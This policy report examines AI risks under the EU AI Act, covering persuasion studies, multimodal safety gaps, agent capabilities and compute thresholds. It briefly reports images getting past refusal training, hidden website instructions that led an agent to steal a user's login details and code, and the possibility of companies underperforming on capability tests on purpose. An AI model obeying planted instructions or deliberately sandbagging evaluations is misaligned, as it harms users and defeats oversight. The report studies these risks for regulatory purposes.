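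A simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates how hiring with language models can bring both harms and benefits. In one version, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In another version, each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose among their offers. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the applicants human reviewers had rated highest.

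Hedden and Raghavan think a real drawback of monoculture is the loss of information. Several independent judgments are usually better than one, and a single algorithm may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate and never learn about others. Combining many algorithms into one could help, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. It would help less if the algorithms' errors were closely correlated.

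Their strongest argument depends on there being a fixed number of jobs, but many other harms have no such limit. If a shared model leaves a drug warning out of one patient's letter, no other patient gains a warning. The argument is therefore a good reply to some claims about exclusion from work, but it offers little reassurance about the use of shared models in hospitals.

Shared behaviour can help stabilise a market as long as the models' common information is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more of the trading the models did, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five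 and seven times its level in a market of random traders. However, each simulated market contained only one kind of language model, and real markets have many other participants who could profit by betting against such a mistake.

Institutions also affect whether AI systems keep behaving alike. In a simulated freight market, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* found that AI agents agreed strongly on the first day about which carriers to use. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules, since prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the agents did. When a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, for example, some customers go elsewhere. Wrong medical advice has no price that rises as more people follow it, so this kind of correction is probably weaker outside markets.

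### Small effects on very many people

Cecchetti and colleagues cite reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, though OpenAI does not publish exact numbers. At that scale, an error that harmed one user in a million each week would harm more than 900 people. Most errors would be unrelated, but small effects are more worrying when they all push in the same direction. Political persuasion is the example researchers have studied most closely.

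In May 2025, X's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly, but some fear that a company could change its chatbot's instructions more subtly and shift the views of millions of people before anyone found out.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Averaged over the study's conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group. Among those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect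 remained a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied many factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. About 19 percent of claims were inaccurate across the experiments, compared with nearly 30 percent in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that these combinations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o with different training after the initial stage.

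Research on AI persuasion bears on the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, although its developer had trained it with less than a tenth of the computing power at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. However, the small model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a specially trained version of GPT-4o chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. The result shows that a small model can be part of a persuasive system, but not that it can be as persuasive on its own.

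*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI models with lay people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. An AI model restricted to short messages at human speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage seems to come largely from how much information a model can supply in a few minutes.

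When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Daily conversations with a chatbot might keep renewing the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the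 end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. One reason for the small effect of hidden persuasion is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. In the hidden-persuasion group, 40 percent never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Participants who had more such conversations weren't noticeably more persuaded, so rarity is only part of the explanation. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

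If 10 million voters used such a chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, or from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained. The chatbot also argued against each participant's existing view, whereas a company that favoured one candidate could win over only the voters who did not already support that candidate. Voters also tend to hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income.

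The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence that harm depends on how a company deploys a model as well as on what the model can do. It is not conclusive, because the hidden instructions were deliberately mild and the researchers had not trained the models to be more persuasive. The researchers also point out that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. So far, researchers have measured large effects in conversations that people were paid to have and a very small effect in conditions resembling everyday use.

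### What voices and pictures add

Voice cloning shows how a new modality can open a new route to harm. Software can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so a fraudster can ring a parent in the voice of a child who needs money, or an accounts clerk in the voice of the company's director. A text model could write the script for such a call, but it could not imitate the familiar voice that people tend to treat as proof of identity. Many voice-cloning tools are specialised products, so general-purpose models are not the only source of the risk. A general-purpose model that can listen and speak could also answer questions during the call, and one criminal could run many calls at once.

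A model that accepts images can help people who do not know how to describe a problem. A student whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, but can photograph the equipment and ask the model what went wrong. The model may then supply practical knowledge that written instructions often leave out and people usually learn from someone beside them. The same help could be useful to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. How much it would help depends on whether the model interprets the photograph correctly and whether the person has the materials and skill to act on the advice.

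Images can also get around safety training. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples, and for a long time most of these examples were text. A model may refuse a typed request but fail to recognise the same request in a picture. A sentence and an image can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, and a filter that checks only the text will miss the problem. Early multimodal models had such gaps, and developers now include images in safety training. Even so, a good safety record with text is weak evidence that a newly added modality is safe.

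The best recent measurements concern ordinary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Of these questions, 316 include an image. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Four people tried one question from each group, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. They then asked 18 models every question six times.

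The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. By that measure, these models averaged 86 percent. This second kind of figure matters more to a hospital that runs the same check on thousands of scans, because occasional failures will reach some of its patients.

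Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. The share is high partly because 58 percent of the questions included an image. AI models classified the errors, though two different models arrived at nearly the same share. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence, as the nine best models were fully consistent on 83 to 97 percent of the question groups without images, but on only 64 to 89 percent of those with images.

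When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones. People showed the opposite pattern to the models and were most accurate on the visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models. A doctor who has seen a chatbot solve a hard calculation may therefore trust it too much to interpret a simple image.

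The models also often failed on the same pictures. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. This supports the premise that models share errors, and the models tested here are far newer than those in the study by Kim and colleagues. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday work.

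The test also helps to separate accidents from misuse. The risk of misuse depends mostly on the model's best answers, because someone who wants harmful advice can ask repeatedly and needs only one good answer. A hospital needs every answer to be right, so patients' safety depends on the model's worst answers. A highly capable but inconsistent model can therefore be useful to criminals and unsafe for patients.

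### One model and several regulators

A fraudster who wants to steal from a medium-sized company could use a single model to find out who approves payments, draft emails in the director's style, write the code for a fake supplier's website and prepare answers for a telephone call. Each step may concern a different authority. The data protection authority deals with the personal information, the financial supervisor with the bank's controls, the telecoms regulator with the call, and the AI Office with the model, so none of them would necessarily see the whole fraud.

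Several laws may also apply to a single lawful product. A hospital tool that reads scans, drafts letters and answers patients' questions may fall under the rules on medical devices, personal data and AI. A very large platform with a built-in chatbot, such as X with Grok, must also comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Hacker and colleagues report critics' concern that the DSA's notion of systemic risk overlaps with the AI Act and with rules on finance, media and elections. Companies may then have to assess the same danger several times, and the assessments may conflict. Critics also note that the AI Act requires systemic risk to be assessed in the model, although many harms appear only in the finished product.

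All this makes the fourth premise plausible, but little measurement supports it. Long before AI, a single fraud could fall under several regulators, and criminals could already combine a translation program, a voice changer and a website builder. To show that a general-purpose model makes matters worse, researchers would need to test whether having these tools in one place makes fraud cheaper, faster or harder to detect. They would also need cases in which an authority missed a warning because another authority held part of the evidence, since overlapping laws alone do not prove that warnings have been missed.

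### Slow adoption and defences that adapt

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether new AI capabilities lead directly to social harm. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. In their view, a new capability has little effect until companies build useful products around it and organisations change how they work. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and similar institutions have strong reasons, and often legal duties, to be careful. The delay gives society time to notice problems and respond.

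Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the most important defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. A model asked to write a polite request for payment cannot distinguish a supplier from a thief, but an email filter can check where the message came from, and a bank can hold a suspicious transfer. To guard against voice cloning, a company can similarly require its clerks to call the director back on a known number, and a bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

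The objection is strong against forecasts that assume every new capability will be used everywhere immediately. The results of Velez and colleagues fit it well, since a persuasive model had little effect when people were using it for other things. But staff sometimes start using AI before their institution decides to adopt it. Manrique and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, in which 40 percent of the judges, lawyers and other court staff who responded had already used ChatGPT or similar tools at work. They describe this use as largely unsupervised. A court may believe it has not adopted AI while many of its staff consult the same chatbot, and it will then have no procedure for handling that chatbot's errors.

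To adapt their defences, people also need failures to learn from. Banks see fraud every day, so they can try a new check and find out within weeks whether losses fall. Emergency planners can't learn from repeated pandemics this way, and a regulator who waited for the first successful attack with an engineered virus would act too late. A shared model with hidden errors falls between these two cases. The hospitals may be able to correct it within hours once someone notices the missing drug warnings, but if they all use the same tool, no hospital's letters will look unusual beside the others.

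## How a model's functions widen, and when the law treats it as changed

A tool that drafts a hospital's discharge letters this year may be ordering blood tests next year. Sometimes the developer has trained the underlying model further, but often the model is unchanged and somebody has connected it to new software or paid for it to run longer on each task. The AI Act's rules on modified models rely mainly on training compute, which rises only when the model is trained further.

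### Seven ways a model gains functions

A developer can widen a model's functions most directly by continuing to train it. The developer might train a text model on millions of captioned images, or give it programming exercises and reinforce the behavior that produces working code. This training changes the model's parameters, also called weights, and every step adds to the model's training compute.

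Other companies can train the model further on a smaller scale, which engineers call fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its old letters so that the new letters the model writes follow the hospital's style. If the developer has published the weights, the hospital can do this on its own computers. Otherwise it sends the letters to the developer, which makes an adapted copy on its computers.

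The other five ways do not change the model's weights. A model can use more computation on each answer by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and starting again when something fails. It can also use tools by writing a request, such as a search query. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. ChatGPT gained web search this way. The software can also give a model memory by saving notes from earlier sessions and adding the relevant ones to the input. To control a computer, a model receives screenshots and replies with clicks and keystrokes, which a program performs.

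Additions like these can turn a model into an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. Several agents can also work as a team, with one dividing up the work and others doing or checking it. They may all run on the same weights.

| Addition | Do the weights change? | Does training compute rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | Yes | Yes |
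| Fine-tuning by another company | Yes, in the adapted copy | Yes, usually by a tiny fraction |
| More computation per answer | No | No |
| Tools and web access | No | No |
| Memory | No | No |
| Control of a computer | No | No |
| Teams of agents | No | No |

Developers usually give a model extra training to prepare it for tools and computer control, so its training compute partly reflects these added functions. But once a model has learned to use tools in general, connecting another one requires no further training.

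### How much extra computation adds

The clearest recent figures on extra computation at the time of use come from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Researchers ran the same models with different limits on tokens per task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more.

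AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, using 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, without any change to the weights.

A separate AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose by about the same amount each time computation grew by the same factor, with no plateau observed.

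Part of the gain can come from repetition. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). This helps only people who can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a patient reading ten medical opinions may not know which is right. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget.

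The evidence on teams of agents is more anecdotal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first attempt, in 2025, lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A later attempt used newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results improved substantially. Because all of these changed at once, it is unclear how much the second agent contributed. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a games console.

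### Late discoveries, new abilities and function creep

People may discover a model's ability late and say that it has "learned" something new, even though its weights have not changed. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that fails with 10 million tokens and succeeds with 30 million has learned nothing in between, so its first score was only a lower limit on what it could do. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so tests with a fixed computation limit may underestimate the newest models most. As prices fall, an attack that costs too much to attempt when a model comes out may be affordable two years later.

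Adding an ability later requires changing the model or the system around it. The speech transcription model in the Commission's guidelines would gain a new ability if its developer trained it to translate. A chatbot that can explain how to pay an invoice gains the ability to pay it when somebody connects the chatbot to a bank account.

Function creep is the gradual use of an existing ability for a new purpose. The term is common in debates about privacy, where it describes organisations collecting information for one reason and then using it for another. Suppose the hospital's tool summarises patients' records for discharge letters, and emergency staff find the summaries good enough to start using them to decide whom to treat first. A mistake that used to spoil a letter can now delay treatment for a heart attack, even though nobody has retrained the model or connected it to anything.

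Better testing before release can find hidden abilities, and rules on modification can cover added ones, but neither does much about function creep. The AI Act relies on its rules for AI systems to address that. The Act lists sorting emergency patients as a high-risk use. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

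This arrangement works when a hospital deliberately changes what its tool is for. But function creep often happens without anyone deciding on it, so the hospital may not realise that it has taken on a provider's duties.

### One life cycle for each model

Under the Act's preamble, providers of systemic-risk models should manage risks throughout a model's life cycle. According to the European Commission's guidelines, that life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which a model learns its general abilities from a vast amount of data. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle. A provider that adds image recognition in March and computer control in September therefore still has one model.

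According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, the draft allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model, but the final version never does.

This spares providers from starting their paperwork again with every update, but it also means their duties continue after release. They must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply their copyright policy throughout. For a systemic-risk model, they must also keep assessing and reducing the risks, which may include more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model starts below that level must keep counting training compute in case later training takes the total above it.

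The count generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates private training data with a model, for example, it must count the computation behind every sample, including those it discards. It need not count computation for safety tests, or the computation customers use to get answers, since that does not train the model. The sevenfold increase in time horizon that AISI measured would add nothing to the total.

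### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when another company changes the model. The Act mentions that people may modify a model into a new one, but does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the modification makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

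The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed number would have treated the two unequally. The Commission also reasons that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. In 2025 it expected few modifications to exceed a third and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

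If modifiers do not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original model took, they must use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models.

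A third of the original compute seems a poor measure of whether a change is significant if a little training can change a model a great deal. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers report seeing institutions fine-tune models with published weights and quickly make material changes to their capabilities, using data sets that were not particularly large and far less than a third of the original compute.

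Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a modification is significant. The Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines say, less precisely, that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, so a company that read only those might feel safer than it should.

### Four changes to one model

Suppose that company A has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU. A third of that is 10^25. Other companies then adapt the model in these ways:

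| Change | Training compute added | Share of original | Provider of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fine-tunes the model on contracts | 10^23 FLOP | 0.3% | A |
| C retrains the model for chemistry research | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | C |
| D connects the model to email, a web browser and a bank account | None | 0% | A |

Company A owes all the duties for its original model, including those for systemic risk. B owes none as a model provider. B's 10^23 FLOP equals the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but this is irrelevant because B did not train a model from scratch. Only B's compute as a fraction of the compute used to train A's model counts. The Commission argues that A cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that A should consider smaller ones like B's in its own risk assessment. Orrick advises original providers to consider adding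 licence terms on modifications, for example to obtain information about performance.

C becomes the provider of the retrained model. C must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. It must also document the retraining and the new data. A remains responsible for the original model.

D has no duties as a model provider. It may have duties as a system provider, such as following the Act's transparency rules if its agent deals with people, and heavier ones if the system's purpose is high-risk. Yet D has arguably changed the model's functions most. B's version writes better contracts and C's has more knowledge of chemistry, but D's can read a message, act on it and send money. Attackers can also manipulate it in ways that hardly matter for a chatbot with no tools. Gardhouse and colleagues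 cite a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and code.

The result depends partly on who makes the change. If A did C's retraining itself, the total would rise to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but A would still have one model and would need to update its documentation and reassess its risks. If A connected the bank account, its continuing duty to assess systemic risk would extend to that connection. B's case could be less clear if B fine-tuned the model through A's online service, because the Commission says that control of the weights may matter in deciding who modified the model.

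Whether retraining a model brings heavy duties can also depend on what the original developer discloses. Suppose company E retrains A's model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the original training compute. If E knows A's figure, it stays below the threshold, which is a third of that figure. If E neither knows nor can estimate the figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. E's retraining exceeds this, so E becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model.

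### Whether rules for models can cover agents

Company D's agent illustrates the main complaint in *Regulating AI Agents*. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates models and systems as separate technical objects and assumes that their risks stay fairly stable and belong to particular companies. But an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can all change after release. When D connects its agent to a bank account, the danger increases but the duties attached to the model stay the same.

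They also find gaps in the Act's division of roles. A company that makes a payment tool for agents is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act relies mostly on contracts to secure its cooperation. Deployers may have the most control over an agent in use because they choose its tools and permissions. But even when the agent is a high-risk system, their only duties relevant to its performance are to keep logs and monitor it.

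The European Commission considers agents already covered by the AI Act. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, is also an AI system. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission calls these views preliminary. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks from agents in April 2026.

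This does not really answer Gardhouse and colleagues, who accept that the Act applies to agents but object that it fits them badly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses their objection better. Its signatories accept that risk assessments should cover the software customers may integrate a model into and the computing resources available during use, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A new tool or a larger computing budget can also be a reason for extra tests.

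Evaluations must match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Providers can do this by giving the model tools, more computation or scaffolding (software that lets it work through many steps). If A expects customers to build agents, it cannot rely on a test in which the model only answers typed questions. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves credit the Code with this requirement and describe its approach to agents' performance as comparatively comprehensive.

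The reply is convincing for tools A can foresee. Before release, A could give its model a browser, an email account and a simulated bank, and check whether hidden text on a web page can make the model transfer money. But A could hardly test it with D's accounting software and permissions. The Code's safety and security chapter also applies only to systemic-risk models, so an agent built on a smaller model may never undergo such tests. Gardhouse and colleagues add that even extensive testing can miss an agent that drifts into harmful methods during a long task, or a criminal who divides an attack into harmless-looking steps.

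They want regulators to keep monitoring how agents behave in use and to pool what they learn, perhaps in the AI Office. They also suggest drawing on contract law, liability law and financial regulation, which already govern many of the areas where agents act. For D's agent, a bank's limit on automatic payments might prevent more harm than another test of A's model, and it would work whichever model D used.

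## Which models carry the extra duties: compute, capability and number of users

Company A must meet the extra duties for systemic-risk models because it trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level above which the AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. A provider can contest that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its modalities and number of users.

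### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Models above the compute threshold don't need such tests to qualify. A model trained with less compute would also qualify if it matched the best models, but the Act does not specify which tests count or what score is enough.

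According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies have to reserve chips for large training runs in advance, according to the passage of the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A company that reserves enough for 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has a working model.

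When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough support. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities. The company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP for 300 engineers therefore could not escape the duties by arguing that few people use it. It would have to show, for instance, that the model performs much worse than the most advanced ones despite its size.

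The Commission can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what the Commission must take into account:

- Size: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, duration or energy use.
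- Modalities: the kinds of input and output, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each, and specific types of data such as biological sequences.
- Abilities: test results, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools.
- Business users: the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.
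- Registered end-users, with no minimum number.

The annex does not specify how much each criterion counts, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment. Reaching 10,000 business users establishes only a model's impact on the market, so it does not make the model systemic by itself. Although having many users can help bring a small model into the category, a large model is not exempt because it has few.

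A provider with new and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Article 52 has no similar procedure for a model that was classified under the compute presumption and later fell behind its rivals.

### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token reflects how training works. The model performs about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can therefore estimate its compute by hand:

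training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens stays below the threshold:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens exceeds it almost fourfold:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

These are two of Meta's Llama 3 models, and the results agree with the figures that the research group Epoch AI uses for them. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the calculation includes only the parameters used.

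If a company does not publish these numbers, outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from the hardware and training time. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Epoch used this method to estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

When even the hardware is secret, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP using this method, could therefore be below the threshold. Providers know their own compute, so they can still tell whether they have to notify, but outsiders may find it hard to spot a provider that failed to notify when it should have.

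### How many models exceed the threshold

At first, the presumption based on 10^25 FLOP of training compute covered very few models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) cited the Commission's view that it captured GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes reached the threshold, and 22 more that it thinks fell short but cannot rule out.

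The newest models on that list date from about mid-2025, so the number must be higher by now. Grok 4, for example, is missing, although Epoch AI elsewhere lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold.

The count of 33 is also imprecise. Epoch rates nine of the compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For Inflection-2.5, a direct calculation gave 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch included the model because it did better in tests than its predecessor, for which the developer had reported 10^25 FLOP. Even the "confident" records in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database may be wrong by a factor of three.

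The figure of 33 is also not the number of models that the law treats as systemic. Some may not be on sale in the EU, and the Commission might treat two entries as one model if the same company developed one from the other. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an official list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The compute threshold suits some modalities much better than others. Of the 33 models Epoch found above 10^25 FLOP, three are video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo) and none are image generators. The well-known image generator Stable Diffusion 3 used less than a hundredth of that compute. An image generator could therefore be among the best of its kind, and produce convincing fake photographs of real people, without coming near the threshold. Annex XIII mentions separate thresholds for each modality but does not set any.

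### A review without a new number

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without repeating the full legislative process.

By the summer of 2025, many people considered the threshold out of date. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, and the Commission planned to brief member states in September.

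In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that work would be postponed beyond 2026. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months.

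The Act's text as of 27 July 2026, including the Digital Omnibus changes, still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission gained its enforcement powers six days later, and the review has led to no publicly known change since.

If the threshold rose tenfold to 10^26 FLOP, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would at first still meet the presumption, among the models for which Epoch gives a figure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the two listed models from the French company Mistral would no longer meet it. But the reduction would probably be short-lived. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly as many as Epoch has listed above 10^25. Its cautious scenario gave about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. The central projection for 2030 was 235.

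The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a compute threshold would have to rise tenfold every 17 months to stay at the same fraction of the compute used in the largest training run.

The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run. In a typical past year, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one, and Epoch AI expects about 11 in 2030. Such a rule would keep the number of covered models small and fit the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. However, a company could not be sure of its duties until it knew how much compute its competitors had used. A dangerous model could also fall outside the presumption when a competitor trained a larger one.

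### What compute predicts and what it misses

Compute is a practical measure because a company can calculate it before it knows what its model can do, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. Compute is also fairly hard to hide or manipulate, because a large training run leaves invoices, electricity bills and data-centre records. A company that wanted a low score on a capability test could put less effort into getting the model to perform well.

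The presumption also does not affect most small companies, because few can afford to train a model with that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

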